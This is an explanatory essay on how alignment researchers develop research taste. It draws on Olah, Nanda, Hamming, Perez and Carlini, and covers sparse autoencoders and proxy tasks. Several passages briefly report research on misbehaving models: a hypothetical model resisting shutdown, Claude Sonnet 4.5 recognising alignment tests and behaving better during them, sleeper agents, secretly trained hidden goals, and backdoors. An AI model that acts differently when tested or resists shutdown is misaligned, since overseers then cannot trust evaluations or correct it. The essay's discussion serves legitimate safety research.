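# Research taste: how alignment researchers learn to choose fruitful problems

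## What is research taste, and why is it slow to learn?

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, above all which problem to work on. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, newcomers need it early. Suppose a new researcher could investigate why a language model resists shutdown in a test, build a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, or check whether an existing monitoring method still works when a model runs for hours. Each project would take months and looks reasonable on paper, but the researcher can't look up which will turn out to matter.

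Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, have written advice on choosing research problems. Both work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain what it does. MATS is a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for a research project. Its staff also interview employers about the skills they look for.

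### Three definitions

Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), which he labelled a rough note, defines taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems to work on. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he contrasted taste with technique, the skill of carrying research out. His examples of technique in machine learning range from training models to small habits in a code editor. A researcher with technique but no taste can produce good answers to questions that don't matter. Olah also counted choosing how to attack a problem as taste, so taste in his sense is still needed after a problem has been chosen.

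Nanda defines taste more broadly. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that it applies at many levels, and that people wrongly think it is only about choosing the project. In the example of the model that resists shutdown, the researcher reads the model's written reasoning, notices several odd things and must choose one to pursue because there isn't time for more. The model could be confused about its instructions. To distinguish confusion from something more worrying, the researcher has to design an experiment, such as rewriting the confusing part of the prompt to see whether the behaviour goes away. Later, the researcher must decide which claim the paper should rest on. Nanda counts all of these choices as taste because each is an ambiguous decision that shapes the project and has no obvious method for getting it right.

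Employers define taste somewhat differently. In a report on interviews from the last quarter of 2025, MATS described it as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects appropriately and set priorities well "without constant guidance". Scoping means narrowing a question until someone can finish the work. Needing little guidance matters a lot to a manager with no spare time, though it would hardly matter to a researcher working alone.

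These differences affect what it means for taste to improve. Nanda separates strategic taste (judging which problem or direction to pursue) from tactical taste (judging which experiment to run next or how to read a result). Olah's definition covers almost only strategic taste, while Nanda's also includes a good deal of tactical taste, which can improve noticeably within one project. So someone who says their taste improved over a summer and someone who doubts that a summer is long enough might both be right.

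### What goes into it

Nanda thinks that talent plays a part in research taste but that researchers mostly learn it. He breaks taste into four ingredients: intuition, a conceptual framework, a strategic big picture and conviction.

When people talk about taste, they usually mean intuition, the quick sense that an idea is promising or that a line of inquiry will take a month and produce nothing. A researcher who glances at a plot and immediately wants to know why one point sits far from the rest is using it. Nanda describes his own as excitement about unexpected structure and an aversion to mess. He says it has a decent hit rate, but that even very experienced researchers get things wrong.

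A conceptual framework is the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher check a gut feeling and sometimes overrule it. For example, most language models process text from left to right, so their internal state at one word cannot depend on later words. A researcher who knows this can reject any hypothesis that requires such a dependence without running an experiment.

Frameworks can be wrong too. One framework Nanda lists is superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping sets of them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that the field misread the main evidence for superposition, and that design flaws in an early image model explain much of what researchers saw. If this is correct, a lot of well-informed judgment about which methods to build rested on a mistake.

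The strategic big picture covers what others have tried, which questions are open and which advances would make others possible. Nanda starts from wanting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) to turn out well, and works backwards to near-term steps. This strategic view has changed what he works on. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda* profile, since mid-2024 he has become more pessimistic about the ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability and has moved towards practical uses such as monitoring. A colleague with the same instincts and technical knowledge, but a different view of what the field needs, could reasonably have kept working on the ambitious form.

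Conviction is the belief in a direction that keeps a researcher going through setbacks such as failed experiments. Nanda considers it useful but dangerous, because people generally develop conviction long before they develop correct intuitions. He often mentors people who start out much too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, and he finds that watching some of those ideas fail tends to help. He recommends staying confident in daily work while regularly stepping back to ask, sceptically, whether the work should continue.

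### Why feedback is scarce

Olah and Nanda both think research taste is slow to learn because somebody usually has to carry out an idea to find out whether it was good, and that can take months. Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on taste each year. Nanda compares the researcher to a neural network in training, which improves with the number and quality of its examples. Researchers get examples much faster for some skills than for others, and Nanda gave 80,000 Hours rough figures for each skill's feedback loop, the time from making a decision to learning whether it was right.

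| Question | Time until the researcher has an answer |
|---|---|
| Does this code work? | Minutes to hours |
| Do I understand this concept? | Hours |
| Was this experiment well designed? | Days to weeks |
| Was this a good direction within the project? | Weeks, perhaps months |
| Was this a good project? | Months |

A researcher who designs one experiment a week gets feedback on experimental design about 50 times a year. If the same person finishes a project every four months, they get feedback on their choice of projects only three times a year.

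Those three results are also hard to interpret. A project can fail because of a poor choice of problem, a bug, or bad luck, and a poorly chosen project sometimes succeeds. Suppose one researcher's projects succeed 60% of the time and another's 40%, a large difference in skill. After four years, when each has twelve results, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance that the weaker researcher has at least as many successes as the stronger one. With 200 results each, about what four years of weekly experiments would produce, that chance would be negligible.

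*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, ideally ones that a person can understand. Researchers could measure how accurately each new design reconstructed the original activity, and the scores improved, but they didn't know how accurate the reconstruction needed to be. After six months, the team felt they had learned little about whether the approach could do what they had hoped.

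The team learned more when Smith, Rajamanoharan and other members tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need little compute and read the model's activity directly. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. Reconstruction scores had provided quick feedback from the start, but researchers could only use them to check whether one autoencoder was better than the last, not to decide whether autoencoders deserved a year of the team's time.

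Some bets take even longer to judge. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he believed people can genuinely understand neural networks with enough effort, and called this a big bet that most others were not making. Several years later, the results are mixed. Nanda's team has given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted substantially over the past year, from its long-term agenda of full understanding towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaving models now, which doesn't mean the old agenda was a bad idea. And Cammarata thinks the outlook for understanding networks is far better than the field had feared. A young researcher would struggle to tell from this episode whose taste was better.

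Nanda therefore advises people entering the field not to worry about taste at first. He says they should learn the skills that have short feedback loops and rely on a mentor's judgment in the meantime. Those without a mentor can do unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers, and drop them freely when they go badly. Olah suggests exercises that provide much more feedback, though of somewhat lower quality.

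### Why employers want it

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports on 31 interviews that MATS held with senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others. It sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, mostly on existing agendas. Connectors link theory to experiment and start new agendas. Amplifiers have enough technical background to be useful as researchers but do their best work managing people and projects.

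Safety teams at the large AI companies, small organisations and funders of independent research all wanted Iterators most. Only growing organisations of roughly 10 to 30 staff ranked Amplifiers higher. Few employers were looking for Connectors, partly because most small organisations already exist to pursue one founder's ideas. One interviewee complained of "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas", which fits Nanda's warning about conviction.

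This doesn't mean that demand for taste is low. Yams and colleagues list both Olah and Nanda as Iterators, and they describe how Iterators can build taste by running many experiments while following the wider debate in the field. But they also found that several growing organisations preferred managers who could compromise, and had noticed that people with strong vision and taste tended to be worse at it.

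By the end of 2025 the emphasis had shifted towards taste. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for its later report, and concluded that taste is perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate in technical researchers. Iterators were still the most in demand, but organisations were short of senior people to supervise juniors, so they wanted hires who could decide for themselves what to do next. They also expected AI to take over more of the execution, and for that reason a majority of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years. In a reply to a reader, the MATS team added that the large AI companies now want something closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at a minimum "Iterators with extreme research taste".

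There is reason to doubt that forecast. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, gave strategic direction to the later report, but in a January 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he predicted that Amplifiers would probably be the most sought-after type within a year or two. He too assumed that AI will lower the technical skill a researcher needs, but he expected this to favor managers rather than agenda-setters. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up.

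Neither report measures demand, either. The 2024 report distils a consensus from anonymous conversations, and MATS describes the later one as a synthesis of interview impressions rather than a quantitative study. Weronika, a fellow in the Astra programme, counted 3,654 AI safety and security vacancies that 80,000 Hours advertised between March 2023 and March 2026, and 43% of them had the tag "research". But no tag separates taste from technique, so the count cannot confirm what the interviewees told MATS.

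Many people are trying to learn research taste on a short schedule. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship ran for about ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Some employers told MATS that even three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This is to be expected from Nanda's figures. In ten weeks, a fellow can get feedback on code hundreds of times and on experimental design a handful of times, but may get none on whether the problem was worth choosing.

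## What makes a problem worth choosing?

Researchers may not learn for years whether a problem was worth their time, so they use rough tests to compare problems before they start. The best-known tests come from *You And Your Research* (1986), a talk by Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent 30 years at Bell Labs. He wanted to explain why some scientists do great work while equally able colleagues do not.

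### Hamming's questions

At Bell Labs, Hamming started eating lunch with the chemists and asked them what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later, he asked which important problems they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were at Bell Labs if their work wasn't important and wouldn't lead to anything important. After that, he had to find other people to eat with.

That autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told Hamming he had thought about the question all summer and found it well worthwhile. He became head of his department a couple of months later and eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others again, which he put down to their inability to ask themselves what mattered. But McCall hadn't changed his research, so the story can't show that picking a more important problem made the difference.

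Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, however large the consequences of solving it would be. Nobody at Bell Labs in his time worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though each would guarantee a Nobel Prize, because nobody had any idea how to start.

A problem that no one knows how to approach today may become approachable next year. Hamming thought that most great scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind, and that when a new idea bears on one of them, they drop everything else to work on it. He also reserved Friday afternoons, about 10% of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science. When one in ten experiments ran on a computer, he told Bell Labs executives that nine in ten eventually would, and they didn't believe him.

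Richard Hamming accepted that luck affects which discovery a scientist makes, but he denied that it explains why some people make several. He pointed to Einstein and to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who seemed to have succeeded too often for it to be chance. Hamming also credited Shannon with courage. Shannon wanted a good code for sending messages and didn't know how to build one, so he asked how well a randomly chosen code would do on average. He proved that the average code is arbitrarily good, so at least one good code must exist, though the proof doesn't show how to build one.

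Hamming was a good observer, but his advice is a set of plausible guesses because of how he gathered his evidence. He read biographies and questioned eminent colleagues, but he never counted the people who followed the same habits and failed. Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 scientists keep a list of important problems, and that 1% of scientists do great work whether they keep one or not. Nine of the ten great scientists will have kept a list, and anyone who interviews only those ten will think lists are essential, even though they made no difference. Hamming did think about talented colleagues who achieved little, but he already knew how their careers had gone when he explained them. He admitted to "a biased sample" only when discussing whether great work is worth the struggle.

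### Will someone else do it anyway?

Hamming repeated a story, which he couldn't vouch for, about physicists at Berkeley who had the data to discover nuclear fission but were too busy building equipment to analyse it. Researchers in Europe discovered it first. Hamming meant the story as a warning to seize opportunities, but since fission was discovered anyway, the Berkeley group could at most have made the discovery happen sooner.

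Olah told 80,000 Hours that research is like a market. Researchers invest in ideas and get a reward if an idea works and nobody else gets there first. One strategy is to work on something everyone agrees is important. This makes the market slightly more efficient, and Olah thinks that getting an important result a week or a month sooner is a real contribution. The other strategy is to beat the market by finding work that most of the field undervalues.

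Olah gave two reasons why someone might manage this. They might have unusual goals, such as caring about AI safety or animal welfare when most of the field doesn't, or an insight that few others share. He put his own bet on understanding neural networks in the second group.

This can conflict with Hamming's rule. When an important problem has an obvious line of attack, other people notice it too, and one more researcher adds less. An idea that nobody else likes has no competition, but it may be unpopular because it is bad. Christian Szegedy, a machine learning researcher whom Olah quotes, said that most of his mistakes came from listening to respected mentors' criticism, and that most of his best work began as ideas everyone dismissed. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from researchers who ignored their mentors and got nowhere. Hamming's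 evidence has the same problem.

### Importance and interest

Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, suggested what he called the anti-Hamming question: what are the most interesting problems in your field, as opposed to the most important, and why aren't you working on them? Olah, who thought this was a great question, advises researchers not to force themselves onto work that doesn't excite them, even if they believe it matters more, because they will be much less effective at it. Hamming might have agreed in part, since he thought people without an emotional commitment to their problem seldom do outstanding work.

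Olah says that ideally, the problems that seem most important would also feel most exciting. Nanda thinks researchers can work towards this by thinking about what the field needs until it affects what excites them, so that they don't have to override their curiosity out of duty. But he is more wary of curiosity than Olah is. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the account of his team's change of direction, warns that researchers easily get absorbed in fascinating but unimportant problems.

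Olah also collected some smaller tests. Rachel Prudden suggests imagining that another group has just published the paper you have in mind, and asking whether you'd be excited to read it. This separates interest in the result from the pleasure of having thought of the idea. Boaz Barak looks for a problem that isolates the main obstacle, even if the result won't sound impressive. Michael Nielsen recommends paying attention to messy fields, because there are probably still simplifying ideas to find there. Nanda's instinctive aversion to mess would steer him away from some of these problems.

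### A procedure for choosing

Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic, says he sometimes chooses an alignment project by starting from a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach. At other times he starts from a technique or result that looks promising and works out what it's good for as he pursues it. He thinks alignment researchers underrate this bottom-up approach, and he has seen many junior people spend a month reading when they could have run an experiment in an hour.

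Perez might wake up wondering whether a model can tell that someone is testing it. He knows people in the field care about this, so he tries some prompts that day. If the answers are interesting, he writes up the experiments and why he thinks they matter, and sends the document to colleagues. For a larger project, he writes about two pages on the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run. The most useful criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely.

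He is wary of any project where one experiment takes longer than a day, because he can't run it overnight and look at the result in the morning. He is also wary of projects that need a month of preparation before the first experiment. There are exceptions. For example, he guesses that reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots, needed many months of skilled work before it produced anything.

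Perez also keeps comparing a project with its alternatives after he has started it. He asks whether a different project would produce more, because a slow project always seems worth continuing when another week will produce something. Alongside his main project, he was paying contractors to write test questions about traits such as power-seeking, and each batch took about a week. One weekend he tried having a language model write the questions, and it worked so well that he dropped his main project.

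One commenter thought this advice would lead to mediocre work. The commenter argued that starting from whatever is quick and widely discussed will reliably produce papers, but that somebody else would have written most of them anyway. In Olah's terms, the objection is that Perez is making the market more efficient when he should be trying to beat it. Perez replied that they probably disagree about whether alignment is short of good ideas or of people to carry them out. He thinks some existing agendas are promising and understaffed, and he told people who dislike his research to ignore his advice.

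He had already said in the interview that junior researchers will do worse with the bottom-up approach unless a mentor checks the overall direction. The approach also suits some questions badly. Before Anthropic's work on sleeper agents (models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears), Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of failure would be worth demonstrating, a question no quick experiment could have answered. Matuschak worries about speed for a different reason. When he carries out an idea as soon as it seems feasible, he often misses a deeper version that he would have found by waiting.

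### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a few readable features, looked like an excellent research problem in 2023. If they worked well enough, researchers could read any internal state of a model, and much of the rest of interpretability would become easier.

They also had a way to attack the problem. Concepts in a language model often correspond to directions, meaning particular combinations of neurons, rather than to single neurons as researchers had hoped. Nanda explained to 80,000 Hours that an autoencoder looks for directions that matter a lot occasionally and hardly at all the rest of the time. The direction for a real concept should behave this way because a model represents a huge number of concepts but uses very few at once. Nobody can define "interpretable" precisely, but a computer can optimise for "rarely active" because it has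 a mathematical definition.

A group in MATS and another at Anthropic showed at about the same time that sparse autoencoders could work. In a tiny model, Anthropic's researchers found three separate features for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. One responded specifically to Base64 that decodes to ordinary text rather than gibberish. Nanda wouldn't have predicted any of this. Anthropic later amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote, including a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs. Sparse autoencoders were a craze in the field for most of 2024, so they were no longer undervalued.

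But a rarely active feature isn't always an interpretable one. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with E and another for the word "elephant", so both are active on "elephant". An autoencoder can make only one active by having the elephant feature also represent the first letter. The other feature then means "starts with E but isn't elephant", which is sparser but much less useful. Later designs reduced this problem, but it shows how improving a network's score on a metric can make the network worse for what researchers want.

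Nanda's team tested autoencoders on detecting harmful requests partly because they expected them to have an edge at this task. A classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. The team trained classifiers on about 4,000 examples, some of which used jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and tested them on different jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, while ordinary linear probes remained nearly perfect. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

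Smith and colleagues didn't think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups were reporting similarly disappointing results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple alternatives did about as well in several uses where the method had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same research, adds that better reconstruction scores may not mean better performance on useful tasks. The method also required a lot of computing power. Nanda estimated that one set of autoencoders his team released took about as much as training GPT-3.

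By 2025 Nanda thought sparse autoencoders were overrated but still useful. He told 80,000 Hours that the method works best when researchers don't know what they are looking for. At Anthropic, several teams competed to discover a goal that colleagues had secretly trained into a model, and a team using a sparse autoencoder won quickly. A group that had tested autoencoders only on this task would have been much more optimistic about them than Smith and colleagues were. Nanda also said he had become much less confident that he could predict which sophisticated techniques would matter.

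### Choosing problems by measurable tasks

Nanda's team changed how it chooses problems, as Nanda (2025) describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team starts with everything it could do to help artificial general intelligence go well. It keeps the problems that seem necessary for that outcome, then the ones that suit interpretability researchers' skills, and finally the ones it can study on today's models.

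*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls the resulting goal a North Star and pairs it with a proxy task that researchers can measure now to track progress towards the goal.

| North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a secret goal into a model and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it |
| Stop models from acting differently during tests | Take a current model that does this and suppress the behaviour |
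| Control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it, without changing the data |

You can check a proxy task by imagining that you've succeeded at it. If success wouldn't convince you that you were closer to the North Star, you need a different task. The reconstruction scores that the team tracked in 2024 fail this check.

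The team's favourite example of a well-chosen problem is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising them. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts, roughly "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put a lot of work into, did no better than this simple method.

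Some problems fail the new test even though the team considers them extremely important. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in that reasoning could be vital. But nobody knows what such models will look like, so the team would rather wait, much as Hamming would have.

Proxy tasks can mislead researchers too. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could get a perfect score on a proxy task and miss every strategic lie. The team also doesn't require a task from the start. Researchers can follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then look for a task that would confirm what they've found. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, and they should extend the deadline at most once.

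### The case for the older aim

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds proxy tasks useful for checking an insight but not much help in finding one. One of its projects began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. After a month or two of trying things, the researchers found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent the character. They thought of measurable uses for it, such as making the model harder to jailbreak, only after finding it. Nanda's team accepts that starting with a proxy task might have led this project nowhere. It attributes the success partly to the Lindsey group's excellent taste and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

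A commenter on the team's post objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful, least of all before developing them. The commenter argued that asking for a practical payoff within ten years therefore steers people away from the most important discoveries. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also calls the approach "quietly broken" because it judges interpretability by a chosen downstream metric.

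Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing. He expects advanced AI to look very different from current models, and thinks a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers know why it works.

Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback, but he thinks ambitious work already has it. For instance, researchers can remove everything from a network except the parts that supposedly explain a behaviour, then measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, so there is plenty of room to improve. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's group has since explained behaviours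 of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The group trained new models designed to be simple inside, so the comparison is less direct, but Gao guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

One commenter replied to Gao that full understanding is impossible because no person can hold all of a large model's detail in their head. The commenter also argued that a more modest version of the goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic approach, but still wanted people to pursue most of the ambitious agendas.

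Nanda disagrees with the ambitious camp mainly about timing. He thinks a method that will be useful in two years should probably be able to do something useful now, and he worries when it loses to simple alternatives. His opponents can answer that the method will catch up in a year and pull ahead the year after, and he admits they could be right. They can also point out that sparse autoencoders, which he still considers useful, came out of ambitious research. His team wants some researchers to continue curiosity-driven science but expects too many to choose it, because many enjoy that work most.

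## How do researchers train their judgment?

A student who knows Hamming's questions can still answer them badly, because each one requires a guess about what matters or what will work. To guess better, the student has to make many guesses and find out which were wrong.

Olah designed his exercises to give researchers faster feedback on their ideas. A mentor can give an opinion on 20 ideas in an hour, while a researcher who finishes three projects a year would need almost seven years to test them all. Random mistakes in the mentor's opinions tend to cancel out over a long list, but the student will also pick up the mentor's consistent biases.

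### Olah's five exercises

In one exercise, a researcher writes a list of research ideas and asks a mentor they respect to rate each from 1 to 10. Nanda recommends setting aside at least an hour with a blank document and aiming for at least 20 ideas. Nanda adds that researchers should rate the ideas themselves before seeing the mentor's ratings. The researcher then thinks about the ideas on which the ratings differ most and discusses them with the mentor.

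Suppose you score 20 research ideas and give an 8 to a plan for testing a lie detector on five more models, but your mentor gives it a 3. When you ask why, your mentor says the five models are so similar that the result is already possible to guess. You can then check whether you could guess the results of your other 19 ideas too.

A mentor's rating is one person's opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Even for the pairs of proposals where the researchers' preferences were clearest, estimated agreement with the recorded choice was only 77%.

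The second exercise is to pay attention when other people try your ideas. If you brainstorm regularly, you'll have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one you carry out, and somebody else will eventually publish a few of the rest. Olah admits that this can be uncomfortable, but it lets you compare your expectations with the result of months of work you didn't have to do.

Another of Olah's exercises is to interview the researchers around you about why they work on their problems, how they chose them and what they think the field as a whole needs. PhD students often use a short meeting with a visiting researcher to pitch their own project, but Olah suspects they'd learn more by asking how the visitor does research. In a reply to the exercises, Preetum Nakkiran agreed that you should ask everyone about their larger goals, because researchers almost never put these in papers.

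Olah also recommends reading about the history of science and thinking about why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. One of his favourite books is Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. This exercise gives weaker feedback than the others because you already know who turned out to be right, and it has the same survivorship bias as Hamming's evidence.

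The last exercise is to criticise your own taste and that of the people you work with, who have probably influenced yours a lot. Olah suggests asking where your community has been wrong over the past few years, and what the best case is for a neighbouring group that chooses different problems. For example, a student who agrees with Nanda about interpretability could write the strongest possible defence of Leo Gao's ambitious approach, then say exactly where they stop believing it. Olah also asks what your taste is ultimately for, and whether the problems that attract you serve that goal.

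Arthur Allshire replied to Olah with an example of a community's blind spot. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, make small changes to the algorithms. But Allshire thinks the biggest improvements have come from better simulations for the systems to practise in. A student who learned the community's taste perfectly would have worked on the algorithms instead.

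### Three failure modes

Olah describes three problems that the exercises won't fix alone. One is getting too attached to a research direction. People often start on a problem because of circumstances rather than a considered decision, then find it hard to leave. Olah suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list the most promising alternatives, after reading new work and talking to people, and asking which you'd choose if you were starting from scratch. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a Google DeepMind team asked much the same question about its own agenda and changed direction.

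Another mistake is trying to choose the perfect problem before doing any research. Olah thinks taste needs both theoretical knowledge and hands-on familiarity with a subject. He suggests helping with somebody else's project, because you can learn how the work goes without committing to the topic or having the stress of leading the project. Short projects of your own also work.

The third is being in the wrong place. Some PhD students have different interests from their advisor and keep adjusting their ideas until the advisor accepts them. The resulting projects are compromises that neither would have chosen, and the student gets little practice at judging what is good. This can happen even when the advisor officially supports the student's plans, since it's hard to keep going when nobody nearby is enthusiastic. Olah suggests either moving or temporarily adopting the group's interests and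 trying to choose well within them. He generally favours moving, but only for students who have thought hard about their interests and found something that actively excites them.

A mentor's ratings can be less useful when the mentor's interests differ from yours. If you want to study how models reason and your mentor only cares about cheap monitoring, a rating of 3 may reflect your mentor's interests more than the quality of your idea. You can only find out by asking for the reason.

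### Learning from three kinds of data

Nanda compares a researcher to a neural network in training, which suggests that researchers can learn faster by finding more examples and by learning more from each one. He distinguishes three sources, which correspond to different ways of training a network.

| Source | Comparison with machine learning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A mentor's answers | Labelled data: each question comes with an answer | The mentor may be wrong |
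| Your own projects | Reinforcement learning: act first, learn from the outcome | Slow, and it's hard to tell which decision caused the result |
| Published papers | Offline data: a fixed record of what others did | Biased, because failed projects rarely appear |

A student has an advantage over a network learning from labelled data, which usually gets the answer without an explanation, because the student can ask the mentor for reasons. If a mentor advises against an experiment because both of the student's hypotheses predict the same result, the student can check for that problem when designing later experiments.

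Most of Nanda's routine is predict-then-check, which means writing down the answer you expect before you see the real one. Here is how a student could do it with a weekly mentor meeting:

1. Before the meeting, write down your questions, the answer you expect to each and the reason you expect your mentor to give.
2. Ask the questions. When an answer surprises you, find out what your mentor knew or considered that you didn't. Do the same when your mentor makes a suggestion you hadn't expected.
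3. Repeat the reasoning back in your own words and ask what you've missed. Keep going until your mentor agrees with your version.
4. Record the decision, then come back when the result is in and work out why it went well or badly.

In the earlier example of a model that resists shutdown, a student expects the mentor to recommend testing more models to see how common the behaviour is. The mentor instead wants to rewrite a confusing line in the prompt. The student paraphrases this advice as "So I should always check the prompt before I test more models." The paraphrase lets the mentor correct a rule that is too general. The mentor explains that the check comes first here because it takes ten minutes and could explain the whole result. If it took a month, the order might be different.

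Nanda considers paraphrasing one of his most effective ways to learn from people. It also helps with mentors who have good judgment but explain it badly, because they can often spot mistakes in someone else's paraphrase.

A student can practise at any time by reading only the introduction of a paper, predicting which methods the researchers used and what they found, and then reading on to compare. Where the researchers did something different, the student can try to work out why. Nanda warns that newcomers often assume there was a good reason for everything in a paper, when even great papers contain arbitrary choices and mistakes. The student may therefore have had the better idea.

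For the student's own projects, Nanda recommends a research log and regular reviews. After a short project, he suggests spending at least an hour reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently, and asking whether the result came from luck, execution or a judgment call. Before spending more than a month on something, Nakkiran writes a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer would be valuable and what he expects to find, and asks for feedback. He suggests that others do the same.

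### Scoring the predictions

If a student also records how confident they are in each prediction, they can check their calibration, the match between their stated confidence and how often they're right. One common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the prediction came true, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

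In a hypothetical example, a student makes ten predictions about a mentor's answers, gives each an 80% chance of being right, and gets six right. Each correct prediction has a squared error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and each wrong one has a squared error of (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64.

| Stated confidence | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 | 0.28 |
| 50% | (6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) / 10 | 0.25 |
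| 60% | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 | 0.24 |

The student would have scored better by saying 50% every time, which takes no knowledge. They were right more often than not, but their overconfidence hurt their score more than their knowledge helped it.

Ten predictions aren't many, though. Someone whose 80% predictions come true 80% of the time will still get six or fewer right out of ten about one time in eight. If the student makes 50 predictions at 80% and only 30 come true, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, because that same person would do this badly only about one time in a thousand. So it makes sense to keep the log for a few months before drawing conclusions.

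Lowering every prediction to 60% would fix the calibration, but the student still couldn't tell which predictions were safer. Suppose they instead gave 80% to five predictions, of which four came true, and 40% to the other five, of which two came true. They would still have six successes, and their score would be 0.20. Telling likely successes from unlikely ones would be much more useful than the calibration fix to a researcher who has to decide which of ten experiments to run.

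The score also doesn't show the student why they missed. Perhaps in three of the four misses, the mentor asked for a comparison with a simpler method, and the student had never thought of it. They could fix that in a week. The score would be the same if the four misses had nothing in common. A correct prediction can also hide a mistake. For example, the student may expect the mentor to reject an experiment because it costs too much, when the mentor rejects it because nobody would care about the result. Nanda's students should therefore predict the mentor's reasons as well as the answers.

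### Carlini's log of ideas

Few researchers publish a record of their own judgment. One exception is Nicholas Carlini, who works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool or manipulate AI systems. His *My research idea logfile, 2016-2019* (2024) contains nearly four years of notes, with comments on how each idea turned out.

Whenever Carlini thinks of something that could make a good paper, he adds it to the end of a text file and returns to what he was doing. A few times a year, when he needs a new project, he skims the recent entries and picks one that still appeals to him. Any project he takes from the file has therefore seemed good to him twice, often months apart. He also finds that waiting can improve an idea, because a new technique can make a hopeless project feasible.

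The file contains a little over 60 entries. Carlini says he pursued about one in five and got nearly ten papers out of them. Going by his comments, other researchers later carried out at least nine of the ideas he had not pursued, or something close to them.

In the summer of 2017, Carlini considered a project to plant a backdoor in a neural network, so that it works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. He decided that it probably wouldn't be interesting. Another group published the idea that year under the name BadNets, and backdoors became a major topic. Carlini later wrote down a harder version, a backdoor that nobody can detect, but a Turing Award winner did this before he could.

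He also misjudged some finished work. He spent a lot of time on a method for detecting manipulated images and got it working better than the best defences of the time, but didn't publish it because he thought it wasn't good enough. He now thinks he was probably wrong. But one of his last entries in 2019, a proposal to extract training data from a language model, led to a paper he considers very important for the field.

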